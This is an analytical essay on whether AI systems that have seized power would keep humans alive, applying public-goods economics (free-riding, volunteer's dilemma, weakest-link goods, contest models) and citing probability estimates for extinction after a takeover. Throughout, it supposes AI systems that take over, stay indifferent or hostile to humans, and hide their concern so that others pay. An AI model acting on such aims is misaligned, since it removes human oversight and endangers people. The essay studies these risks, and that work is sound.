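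In 2025, Greenblatt guessed there was about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems that had taken over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motivation would not be enough, which left roughly a 70 per cent chance that the systems would have the motivation and that it would be enough. He also thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that they would be strongly motivated, meaning willing to use more than a thousandth of their resources to keep humans alive.

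He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent. He attributes about 15 percentage points of this to industrial expansion, about 5 to killing during the takeover, and about 4 to AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something as bad to them.

The 85 per cent includes the effect of outside trade as well as kindness. When a reader asked how much of it came from trade, Greenblatt said maybe 60 per cent, with the rest coming from AI systems that care about humans for their own sake. He later put the chance that AI systems would care enough, without trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 per cent. The 35 per cent is more relevant to a group of AI systems that might each leave the spending to the others, because outside trade could give a single system enough reason to act.

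A critic who replied to Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would have any of these reasons to care even slightly at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Preferences acquired in training accounted for about 1 per cent, trade with humans in other branches for another 1 per cent, and dealings with aliens, present or expected, for 5 to 10 per cent. The critic argues that an AI would care about humans in the right way only if alignment had gone very well, in which case it probably wouldn't have taken over. The critic thinks an AI with some leftover interest in humans would be far more likely to run crude imitations of people that constantly praised it.

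Greenblatt's 35 per cent and the critic's 1 per cent are estimates of nearly the same thing. The critic treats a takeover as strong evidence that AI systems don't care about humans in the right way. Greenblatt thinks a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely to arise even if developers don't seriously try to align AI systems beyond what is commercially useful.

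## How much AI systems would pay if each decided alone

Even if AI systems care slightly about humans, the number of systems that share power can decide whether anybody pays.

### Concern, power and the bill

A simple model illustrates why, though it is not a finding from research on AI. It covers only upkeep, which means supplying what humans need to live, and leaves out defending them from other AI systems.

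Let c be the cost share. Let a be the largest fraction of its own resources that an AI would give up to keep humans alive, and let s be its share of all resources. The most it would give up is then a × s of everything, so it would pay the whole bill by itself if

a × s ≥ c.

If all the systems pay in proportion to what they own, each gives up a fraction c of its holdings. They would all prefer this to letting humans die if

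a ≥ c.

With N equal systems, s is 1 ÷ N, and the condition for paying alone becomes a ≥ N × c. If a is below c, the systems don't care enough to pay even together. If a is between c and N × c, every system would pay its share, but none would pay the full cost alone. If a is above N × c, any one system would pay the full cost to keep the humans alive, though several willing systems might each wait for another to pay first.

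Suppose the cost share is a billionth and there are 1,000 equal systems. If a is one in 100,000, each system would give up as much as 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ of all resources, which is ten times the cost. If a is one in 100 million, each would give up at most 10⁻¹¹, a hundredth of the cost. Together, the 1,000 systems would still give up as much as ten times the cost, but none would pay it alone. A system with that much concern would pay alone only if it held at least a tenth of all resources.

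| Largest fraction an AI would give up (a) | Share of all resources it needs to pay alone | Most equal systems at which each would still pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | All of them | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1 million |

How worrying this is depends on how uncertain one is about a. Suppose someone thinks a is between one trillionth and one, with each factor of ten equally likely. Then the chance that a is below a billionth is 25 per cent, however many systems there are. The chance that a falls in the range where all the systems would share the cost but none would pay it alone is about 8 per cent with ten systems, 25 per cent with 1,000 and 50 per cent with a million. With more than a billion equal systems, none could pay the full cost alone even if it gave up everything it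 had.

The same reasoning applies to Greenblatt's estimates. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, counting motivation from outside trade. About 30 percentage points of that are for systems that would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. With that much concern, even among a million equal systems, each would be willing to keep humans alive if no others helped. The other 55 points are for a slighter concern, where the outcome may depend on how the systems divide power.

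N is the number of separate decision-makers, so a million copies of one model that act together count as one system. If a handful of developers each built one such system, N might be below ten, and the range would span less than a factor of ten.

The model also assumes that keeping humans alive takes a quantity of resources that any system could provide. That fits food, air or redirected sunlight, but not a pause in industrial growth, which accounts for most of the published cost estimates. A system of any size would pause alone for a month only if *a* were at least 0.06, the share it would lose to rivals that doubled every year. Even then, the pause would help no one if the other systems kept building over the human habitat.

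### Whether the most powerful AI settles the matter

AI systems are unlikely to own equal amounts. Suppose one system owns a tenth of everything, 900 others own a thousandth each, and all of them would give up one part in 100 million. The large system would pay the whole cost, and the small ones would pay nothing.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), summarised in Wikisum's *Olson*, the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. He also described the result as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. That word is a little misleading, because the large member pays for the good because it is worth more to that member than it costs, and would pay just as much if the small members did not exist.

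Whether a group of AI systems is privileged depends on the largest value of a × s, which may not belong to the most powerful system. Suppose the largest system owns 60 per cent of all resources and is indifferent to humans, while the second largest owns 20 per cent and would give up one part in 100 million of its share to keep humans alive. The second would pay up to two billionths of all resources, which is twice the cost, so humans would live. If it owned only 5 per cent, it would pay at most half the cost, and it would have to care twice as much to cover all of it.

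A giant AI system's indifference therefore doesn't by itself doom humans, as long as the system leaves them alone, though a hostile one might doom them. But an indifferent system doesn't contribute its own resources to keeping them alive. Suppose that the remaining 40 per cent of resources belonged to 400 equal systems, each willing to give up one part in 100 million of its share. Together they would be willing to give four times the resources needed to keep humans alive, but each alone would give only a hundredth of what is needed.

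### What happened in NATO

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to countries that face a common enemy. Its example is two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 40. Once they are allies, each country's defence protects both. Little Atlantis already has 100 units, more than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The alliance ends up with 100 units instead of 140, and Big Atlantis pays for all of them.

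Olson and Zeckhauser call a country "larger" if it places a higher absolute value on the good. If two countries have equal incomes, the more worried one pays more than its share. That value corresponds to a × s, where either size or concern can make an AI the one that pays.

Income effects make the result less extreme. Free defence leaves Little Atlantis richer, and it may spend some of the gain on more defence. It then pays part of the cost, but a smaller share than it receives of the benefits.

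Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between a country's income and the percentage it spent was 0.49, which is statistically significant. It was 0.64 with separate data for 1960.

The effect was real but much milder than in the story of the two Atlantises. By the paper's figures, the United States had 60 per cent of the members' combined income and did about 71 per cent of their military spending. The other 13 countries, with 40 per cent of the income, still did 29 per cent of the spending. The correlation also depends heavily on individual countries. Without the United States it falls to about 0.36, which is too low to be significant. Without Portugal it rises to about 0.73. Portugal was poor but spent 7.7 per cent of its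 income on its forces for a reason unrelated to NATO, since it was using them to suppress an independence movement in Angola.

Another comparison within NATO is more persuasive because it involves the same countries under a different rule. Members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots according to fixed percentages, so no country could leave the next pipeline for another to buy. Under this rule, the richer members paid a smaller fraction of their incomes than the poorer ones, with a correlation of −0.54. But the change of rule may not be the only cause. The pipelines and depots were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the countries they stood in, so those countries had their own reasons to pay.

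Foreign aid is closer to the case of AI systems and humans, because donors pay for people who can do little for them in return. Olson and Zeckhauser found that countries with larger incomes gave a larger percentage of their income as aid. The correlation was 0.77 in 1960, but in 1962 it was 0.44 among 12 countries, just short of significance. They decided to wait for more research. Many donors gave mainly to their own present or former colonies, so each had a private reason to give.

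Scholars dispute how well the theory has held up since the 1960s. Zeckhauser, looking back on the paper, claims that its central point has proved right in many settings. He cites OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, where Saudi Arabia had to cut production disproportionately to keep prices high for everyone. E-IR, an international relations website, reports three objections to calling NATO's large members exploited: these members may gain dominance over their allies, their arms industries profit from military spending, and they can use their forces for their own purposes. If the objections are right, the United States was partly buying benefits for itself, and its high spending is weaker evidence that a large member will pay for a good that everyone shares.

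A NATO member's army was also useful at home, but an AI that kept humans alive would get few side benefits of this kind. Small systems would therefore have less reason to contribute than small NATO members did, and the large system's only reason would be its concern for humans.

The large system would also find it hard to bargain its way out of contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser note that the United States could not credibly pressure its allies to spend more by threatening to disarm, because any savings would be worthless if the Soviet Union then took away American independence. A large country also loses more than a small one by withdrawing its contribution, and gains less from successful bargaining. A large AI system that wanted humans to live would be in the same position. It could threaten to let them die unless the others contributed, but the others would know that it couldn't undo the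 deaths and would mind them more than any other system.

Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to the pattern. A country in an all-out war may want defence so badly that it doesn't cut back when its allies do more. Britain maintained or even increased its war effort as American forces grew between 1941 and 1944. AI systems that care only slightly about humans are very far from this case.

### Why an almost equal partner pays nothing

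*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the general theory of voluntary giving to public goods. In its model, each person decides how much to give while taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. Under very weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of gifts in which nobody wants to change their own. A small transfer of wealth between two givers leaves the total given unchanged, because each adjusts their gift by exactly the amount they gained or lost.

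Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, present a short proof. Let G be the total of all gifts. To any one giver, the gifts of others are as good as extra income, because it could cut its own gift by the same amount. So a giver with wealth w that gives g behaves as if it had w + (G − g) to spend. Let R(G) be the amount of spending power at which it would choose a total of exactly G. At the equilibrium, every giver has

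w + G − g = R(G).

Adding this up over n givers, whose R may differ, gives

(total wealth of the givers) + (n − 1) × G = (sum of the R(G)).

Only the givers' total wealth appears in the equation. The way they divide it among themselves therefore has no effect on G.

If everyone has the same preferences, every giver keeps the same amount for itself, w − g = R(G) − G. Anyone who owns less than that gives nothing. Faias and colleagues describe this amount as the minimum income required to be a contributor.

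When AI systems care only slightly about humans, this minimum is almost as much as the largest system owns. Suppose each AI would spend one part in 100 million of its spending power on humans, counting other systems' gifts to humans as part of that spending power. The largest system gives that fraction and keeps the rest. A second system gives only if it owns more than the largest has kept, which is 99.999999 per cent of what the largest started with. A system that owned 99 per cent as much as the largest, and cared as much about humans, would give nothing.

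If 1,000 systems with these preferences were exactly equal, they would all give something, but together they would give only about as much as one of them would have given alone. This is 10⁻¹¹ of all resources, a hundredth of what is needed to keep humans alive, as in the simpler model. The systems fail to provide enough in both models, although here they can give any amount and do give a little.

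Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, finds that under the theory, the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows. According to Faias and colleagues, his result is that only the richest person gives in a large enough group.

Making owners more equal can therefore reduce how much they give to a good they share. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list this among the surprising results of the 1986 theory. For example, an AI system with a tenth of all resources and a concern of one part in 100 million would pay for human survival, but if it split into 100 equal systems with the same values, none of them would.

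The reverse also holds. Faias and colleagues describe a group of three in which only one person gives. If the other two each hand that person a dollar, the giver is two dollars richer and gives more. Both of the others are better off if the extra giving is worth more than a dollar to each. However, neither would hand over the dollar without knowing that the other would too, which is the original problem.

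The 1986 theorem that a small transfer of resources among givers changes nothing does not carry over to human survival. It applies to goods that people can buy in any quantity. Keeping humans alive takes a fixed amount of resources, so a small transfer can determine whether they survive. At a concern of one part in 100 million, a system with 9.9 per cent of all resources would let humans die, and one with 10 per cent would save them.

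### People give more than the theory predicts

Andreoni concluded that the theory has little, if any, predictive power for charity. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) lists the three facts he cited against it. Over 85 per cent of American households gave to charity, although the theory predicts that only the very rich would. Gifts were large, averaging more than $200 per household in 1971 and $70 even in the poorest quarter. And when governments spent an extra dollar on charitable causes, private giving fell by only 5 to 28 cents, whereas the theory predicts a fall of nearly a dollar.

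Economists usually explain this by saying that people enjoy giving, apart from what the gift achieves. It is far from certain that AI systems would enjoy it too. An AI that calculated carefully and cared only about whether humans survived might fit the 1986 theory better than people do.

Chung offers an explanation for giving that doesn't assume people enjoy it. People have different favourite causes, though economists have tended to treat charity as a single good. If one person gives to animal welfare and another to the environment, neither can rely on the other to fund the cause they care about most. In Chung's model, free-riding reduces giving to almost nothing in a large city if too many residents favour each cause. If the number of causes grows with the number of residents, each resident still gives at least a minimum share of income.

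Chung's idea could remove the free-rider problem for AI systems. Suppose 1,000 equal systems each cared about a different 8 million people, and the bill divided evenly among them. Each system would own a thousandth of all resources and face a thousandth of the bill, so it would pay if a were at least c, which is the same condition as for paying together.

There are two reasons not to count on this. First, much of the cost can't be divided, because a breathable atmosphere serves everyone, as does a pause in growth. Second, systems trained in similar ways would probably care about much the same thing, so they would be more like Chung's crowd with a single cause. Even if their interests did differ, some people might have no AI that favoured them.

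### One owner or many

Forethought's research on moral public goods allows a direct comparison between one owner and many. Forethought asks what people in a very rich future society would buy if each cared a great deal about private projects and only a little about something they all valued. It assumes that they can buy three things. "Basics" are food, shelter and luxuries. "Self-sims" are private projects, such as simulations of oneself. "Consensium" is something everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. If x, y and g are the amounts spent on the three, with g counting everyone's spending on consensium, a person's utility is

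u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

A dollar spent on self-sims is worth 0.025 to the buyer, five billion times as much as a dollar spent on consensium. Basics become less valuable as the buyer gets more of them, so the buyer switches to self-sims after the first $400. Forethought sets total wealth at $100 trillion and divides it in three ways.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
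| One owner | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the last row, everyone must put the same amount into consensium. A dollar from each person therefore buys $10 billion of it, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person. That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so people give up self-sims completely and cut their basics to $100 each. With fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar of self-sims would be worth more, and coordination would achieve nothing.

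In this example a single owner funds the shared good no better than a scattered crowd does. The two differ when people also get less and less out of extra private spending. In an appendix, Forethought takes the utility function

u = xᵖ + k × gᑫ,

where p and q are between 0 and 1 and k is the weight on the shared good. It shows that scattered owners who don't coordinate spend the least on the shared good, a single owner spends more, and many owners who coordinate spend the most.

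The case where p and q are both one half makes the reason easy to see. The ratio of shared to private spending is then

k² ÷ N for N owners deciding alone,

k² for a single owner,

k² × N for N owners who coordinate.

With illustrative values of k = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the scattered owners spend 0.001 per cent of all resources on the shared good, the single owner spends 1 per cent and the coordinated owners spend 91 per cent. The single owner spends more than the scattered owners because it soon runs out of private uses that are worth much, while a thousand owners have a thousand sets of private wants to satisfy first.

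The order depends on people's preferences. Forethought gives the example of people who each want exactly one unit of private spending. A single owner keeps one unit and spends the rest on the shared good, while a thousand owners keep a thousand units, even if they coordinate, provided the shared good matters little enough to them. Forethought is uncertain which preferences people will have but leans towards constant returns, partly because very rich people would already have all they wanted of anything else.

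### A small bill that nobody needs to exceed

Consensium can absorb any amount of money, but human survival has a fixed and very small cost, and spending beyond that saves nobody. So even the arrangement that gives the least to a shared good may fund survival. In the example with 1,000 scattered owners, their total of 0.001 per cent of everything is 10,000 times the cost of keeping humans alive. They would fall short only if they cared much less. When k² is small, it is roughly the fraction that a single owner would give, so it corresponds to a. The scattered owners' total is then about k² ÷ N, which is too small to cover the cost exactly when a is below N × c.

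A billionth of Forethought's $100 trillion is $100,000. None of the 10 billion people could pay that alone, because each owns only $10,000. If they split it equally, each would pay a thousandth of a cent.

When the total cost is fixed, it also matters whether one ruler pays it all or many can agree to share it. Forethought argues for spreading power widely, provided people can still coordinate, because each person pays less for a good when more people share its cost. Whether this argument extends to AI systems paying for human survival depends on how they value resources.

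Suppose each AI would give up a fixed fraction of whatever it owns to keep humans alive. A single ruling AI would pay if that fraction is at least c, and so would many AIs that share the cost. Dividing power among such systems therefore doesn't make them more willing to pay, and it puts humans in danger if the systems fail to agree.

If every extra galaxy is worth as much to an AI as the last, a single AI in control would give up the 20 galaxies needed to keep humans alive (a billionth of those within reach) only if it valued human survival at least that much. The same is true of any one of many systems, provided it has 20 galaxies to give. Dividing power among many systems therefore doesn't make humans less likely to be saved, and it makes them more likely to be saved if the systems can agree to split the 20 galaxies between them. A thousand systems would do so even if each valued human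 survival at only a fiftieth of a galaxy.

| How an AI values resources | Concern needed from a single ruler | Concern needed if N equal systems decide alone | Concern needed if N equal systems share the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a fixed fraction at most | c | N × c | c |
| Values every galaxy equally | 20 galaxies | 20 galaxies | 20 ÷ N galaxies |

Forethought expects owners of the second kind to end up with most of the resources, because they are more willing to risk what they have nearby for a chance at much more far away. If AI systems are like that too, dividing power is less dangerous than the model at the start suggests. But the hopeful argument is also weakest in that case, because 20 galaxies is a lot for an AI to give up for something it cares about only slightly.

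Forethought also considers people who give a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared causes whatever the price. It thinks most people give this way today, since learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar rarely changes how much they donate. An AI that spent a fixed fraction on humans regardless of what other systems spent would never free-ride. A thousand such systems would keep humans alive without any agreement if the fraction were at least c.

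## When one payer is enough and when everyone must comply

The calculations so far treat human survival as a cost that somebody has to pay. That works for food and shelter but not for the atmosphere, because no AI can keep the air breathable by paying more while another is ruining it. A public good's aggregation rule (economists say "aggregation technology") is how separate contributions combine to determine the amount of the good, and different parts of human survival follow different rules.

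### Totals, maximums and minimums

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules that matter in practice. Let x₁ to x_N be what the N members of a group contribute, and X the amount of the good that each member gets.

Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N. When colleagues collect money for a leaving present, only the total matters.

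Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_N). When friends each look for a holiday flat to share, only the best find matters.

In a weakest-link problem, the level of protection everyone gets equals the smallest individual contribution, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N). For example, when farmers along a river each maintain the bank beside their own land, the water comes in where the bank is lowest.

Hirshleifer argues that free-riding does the most damage under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule. Once one friend finds a good flat, the others don't need to search, so each has a reason to let the others look. A farmer can't leave the work to the neighbours, because the flood will come in through any neglected stretch of the bank. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support this ordering.

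However, weakest-link tasks are not safer for humans, because Hirshleifer's result assumes that every member wants the good. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) considers two people who each match the other's contribution up to a personal limit, so they end up at the lower limit. If one farmer would build to three metres and the other to one, they get one metre of protection. An AI that is indifferent to humans has a limit of zero, so under this rule a single such AI brings the whole group's contribution to zero.

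Hirshleifer also uses the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. AI systems would have no such incentive, since the death of humans wouldn't endanger them.

Many goods fall between these rules. Hirshleifer suggests ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce summation, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces weakest-link. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the names "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for cases less extreme than Hirshleifer's.

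With a threshold good, the group gets everything once contributions reach a fixed cost C, and otherwise gets nothing:

X = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≥ C, and X = 0 if not.

Passengers who pool their money to hire a bus must raise the full fare, because nine tenths of it would get them no trip. One rich passenger could also pay for everybody.

### Asteroids, vaccines and smallpox

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems similarly in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort", slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, and eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. His table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, has a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Barrett considers agreements on restraint hard to enforce, whereas a single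 best effort normally needs little enforcement. AI Impacts applies these categories to governments developing AI, not to AI systems deciding what to do about humans.

Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that if an asteroid threatened to kill everyone, a single country would have good reason to deflect it alone. But Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, thinks leaders would still rather pass the cost to another country that could afford it, so even goods like this tend to be undersupplied.

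In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett says that one country will probably pay for a good of this kind if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. This is the same condition as a × s ≥ c. The United States met it for polio vaccines, although a private American charity funded the research. The rest of the world then used the vaccines too. But polio and asteroids threaten whoever pays to stop them, while an AI that paid for human survival would not be protecting itself.

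Smallpox eradication required both money and universal compliance. Outside aid came to only about $98 million over roughly ten years. By the figures in Barrett's chapter, the United States alone gained about $150 million a year from eradication, since it no longer had to vaccinate. It could have provided all the outside aid and earned it back in eight months. Yet voluntary contributions were meagre, and the programme nearly failed. This is a reason not to assume that somebody will pay for human survival just because it costs little.

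Eradicating smallpox also required every country to comply, because any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, 14 years before the country's government fell. Resources doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

### Four tasks for keeping humans alive

The table below applies the economists' rules to what humans would need from AI systems. Its entries come from economic theory, not from research on AI.

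| Task | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying food, energy and shelter | Threshold; one payer is enough | The cost is fixed, and spending beyond it saves nobody |
| Keeping a backup colony or stored copies of people | Best-shot | Humans survive if the best-protected refuge does |
| Not wrecking the atmosphere or blocking sunlight | Weakest-link | One polluter can undo the restraint of all the others |
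| Policing such harm | Depends on relative strength | The enforcers must be stronger than the systems doing the harm |

Damage to the atmosphere depends on the total, so one small polluter among many careful systems would do little harm at first, but it could do a great deal if it kept growing. Suppose 1,000 equal systems each give off a thousandth of the waste heat that people can tolerate. If 999 of them stop growing and one doubles its output every year, after ten years that one gives off the whole tolerable amount by itself. Redwood Research makes a similar point about industry in general: if even some AI systems want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

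A backup colony is close to a pure best-shot good, but spares are useful if any colony might fail. If each of three colonies had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. A small colony would preserve the species but would not save most of the people now alive. Stored copies could include everyone, but they would help only if some AI later ran them.

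Policing resembles a threshold good when few systems misbehave. If one of 1,000 equal systems exceeds the pollution limit, any two of the others may be strong enough to stop it. If 400 exceed it, most of the remaining 600 may have to help stop them.

### Each hoping that another will pay

Even when one payer is enough, humans may die because every AI leaves the paying to another. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of debris on a busy road. Any driver could phone the authorities, but each may think another will. Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

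In the volunteer's dilemma, N players decide at the same time whether to pay a cost C. If at least one pays, every player gets a benefit v larger than C. If several pay, each pays the full cost. An outcome in which exactly one player pays is stable, but identical players who can't talk have no way to agree on who pays. Suppose instead that each player refuses with the same probability q.

A player who pays gets v − C for certain. A player who refuses gets v unless all N − 1 others refuse too, which is worth v × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Players will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, so

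q^(N−1) = C ÷ v.

All N players refuse with probability q^N. Therefore

chance that nobody pays = (C ÷ v)^(N ÷ (N−1)).

| Cost as a share of the benefit (C ÷ v) | 2 players | 10 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 89% | 90% |

When paying costs a hundredth of the benefit, the chance that nobody pays is 1 in 10,000 with two players and about 1 in 100 with a thousand. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, find it surprising that this chance keeps rising as the group grows. But it never exceeds the cost divided by the benefit (C ÷ v), which here is 1 in 100. With a thousand players, each pays only about 0.46 per cent of the time, but that still makes about 4.6 payers on average.

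A larger group is therefore not very dangerous if each member's concern stays the same. It is more dangerous if each AI will give up only a fixed fraction of what it owns. Suppose that fraction is one part in 100,000, the cost share is a billionth, and v is the most that each of N equal systems would pay. Then C ÷ v is N ÷ 10,000. The chance that nobody pays is 1 in 25 million with two systems, 1 per cent with a hundred, 10 per cent with a thousand and 50 per cent with 5,000.

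Diekmann also notes that players in this equilibrium do no better on average than if they had paid, because the risk that nobody pays cancels out the benefit of a possible free ride. He concludes that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. AI systems probably could, and might then choose a payer, though they would still have to keep to the agreement.

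Other assumptions lead to more hopeful results. Guha's *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (2020) considers players who dislike unknown odds. As the group grows, the chance that somebody volunteers may fall at first, but it reaches 100 per cent in larger groups, where some players always volunteer and others never do. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls quickly as more players volunteer, and if that cost is low enough, a larger group may be more likely to succeed. Feeding humans could work like this, since two willing systems could each provide half the food.

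### Waiting until it is too late

AI systems would not all have to decide at the same moment. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies a game in which players can wait for somebody else to act. *Toilet cleaning and department chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) describes it as a game in which everyone values the good equally, but each player knows only their own cost. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost eventually gives in.

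A simpler version, in which every player has the same known cost C, gives an idea of how long this could take. Let b be what each player loses by going another day without the good, and h the chance per day that any one player steps in. A player has no reason to prefer acting now to waiting another day if

(N − 1) × h × C = b.

The left side is what the player can expect to save because somebody else may act first. The average wait is 1 ÷ (N × h) days, which is close to C ÷ b in a large group. If a day's delay is a hundredth as bad for each AI as paying, the average wait is about 100 days, and there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody has paid after 30 days.

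Bilodeau and Slivinski's examples include getting up for a crying baby and cleaning a shared toilet, where waiting is unpleasant but the job can still be done afterwards. Humans without food, however, would die within weeks or months. An AI that wanted them to survive but didn't mind if they went hungry would lose nothing by waiting until the last moment. If every system did this, they would end up playing Diekmann's game after all. Even if one then agreed to help, it might need months to build something that people needed within days.

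If the players know each other's costs and benefits, however, there may be no delay. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, the players have limited time, and each reaches a point when the job is no longer worth doing. The last player to reach that point will have to do the job if no one else does it first. The others know this and wait, so that player gains nothing by waiting and does the job immediately. Other things being equal, this player has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Among AI systems, it would be the one with the largest a × s, but an AI might hide how much it cared in the hope that another would pay.

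The AI that took on the job of keeping humans alive would not necessarily be the one that would treat them best. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that players' preferences about how a job is done don't affect who does it, as long as each player would rather leave it to any other player than do it themselves. An AI that wanted humans to live comfortably on Earth might therefore leave the job to another AI that would keep them in a shelter.

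### Splitting the bill

AI systems could also each pay part of the cost, which matters most when none would pay all of it. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, study a threshold good, which is provided only if total contributions are high enough. People can contribute any amount and get their money back if the total falls short. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed such goods in 1989. These games usually have many equilibria.

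Suppose 1,000 equal systems would each pay at most a hundredth of the cost of keeping humans alive. If each pays a thousandth, they cover the cost exactly. This is an equilibrium, because if any system paid less, humans would die, and if any paid more, the extra would save nobody. Another equilibrium is for 200 systems to pay a two-hundredth each and the other 800 to pay nothing. So systems that all want humans to live may still argue about who pays.

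Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because a single system that changed its mind would save no one. This equilibrium disappears if any system would pay the whole cost alone. Barrett thinks countries are likely to supply a good that is worth more to them collectively than it costs, but that they would need to coordinate their contributions.

Splitting the cost exactly also requires the systems to know the total. Barbieri and Malueg allow for uncertainty about this threshold. If AI systems were unsure how much humans needed, a system that contributed slightly less would make human deaths only slightly more likely, so it would again have an incentive to cut its contribution. Refunds would not help much either, since no AI could recover food that people already ate.

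### What one caring AI could do alone

An AI with enough resources and concern could feed and house humans, and store copies of them, even if no other system contributed. But however much it cared, it could not keep the atmosphere safe unless it could force or pay the other systems to restrain themselves.

The caring AI could, however, make humans less dependent on other systems' restraint. People in sealed shelters don't need Earth's air or natural sunlight, so a single system could pay for shelters instead of relying on every system to preserve both. The caring AI would have to finish the shelters before conditions outside became deadly, and other systems would still have to leave them alone. But an AI that wants to keep its own land and machines must protect them from rivals anyway, and humans living on that land would share the protection.

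## Supporting humans compared with defending them

Even if feeding and housing humans took only a billionth of all resources, protecting them from other AI systems could take thousands of times more. The resources needed for protection depend on how much those systems will use to get past it, while the resources needed for food and housing depend on human bodies and the machinery that supplies them.

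### A contest over human survival

Economists study rivalries like this with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning depends on what both sides spend. In the standard version, from Gordon Tullock, each side's chance equals its share of total spending. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that such models fit battles, lawsuits and election campaigns as well as lobbying.

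Suppose one AI wants to protect humans and another has plans that would kill them. Let D be what human survival is worth to the defender, A what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, and x and y what they spend. The defender's expected gain is

D × x ÷ (x + y) − x.

The defender keeps spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit. The attacker does the same, so

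D × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1 and A × x ÷ (x + y)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x ÷ y = D ÷ A. The defender's chance of winning is therefore p = D ÷ (D + A), and putting this back into the equations gives

x = D × p × (1 − p) and y = A × p × (1 − p).

If D is 9 and A is 1, the defender spends 0.81, the attacker spends 0.09, and the defender wins 90 per cent of the time. A unit can be any amount, such as a billionth of all resources. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this research, derives the result for any number of contestants. The table below keeps the defender's stake at 9 and varies the attacker's.

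| Attacker's stake | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Chance that humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 81 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 10% |
| 891 | 0.09 | 8.82 | 1% |

When an attacker has little to gain, the defender never needs to spend more than that small amount, however much it cares about humans. If rivals want Earth only for its matter and energy, which are worth about a billionth of all resources to them, defending humans will take less than a billionth of all resources. A defender that valued human survival at nine billionths would then probably succeed. But the model describes a single contest, and a defender with a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten separate contests would win them all only 35 per cent of the time.

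When the attacker's stake is large, as in the last row, a mildly concerned defender spends almost nothing, because no amount it would be willing to spend could improve the odds much.

### Several defenders and several attackers

Splitting the same concern among several AI systems weakens the defence. Suppose nine systems each value human survival at 1, instead of one system valuing it at 9. Each system considers only its own benefit when deciding how much to spend, so together they spend only as much as a single system with a stake of 1. Against an attacker with a stake of 1, they spend a total of 0.25, and humans survive half the time. If the nine could agree to act as one, the chance of survival would return to 90 per cent. *The theory of contests* derives the general result that if every unit of effort costs the same, a group's total effort doesn't depend on how many members it has.

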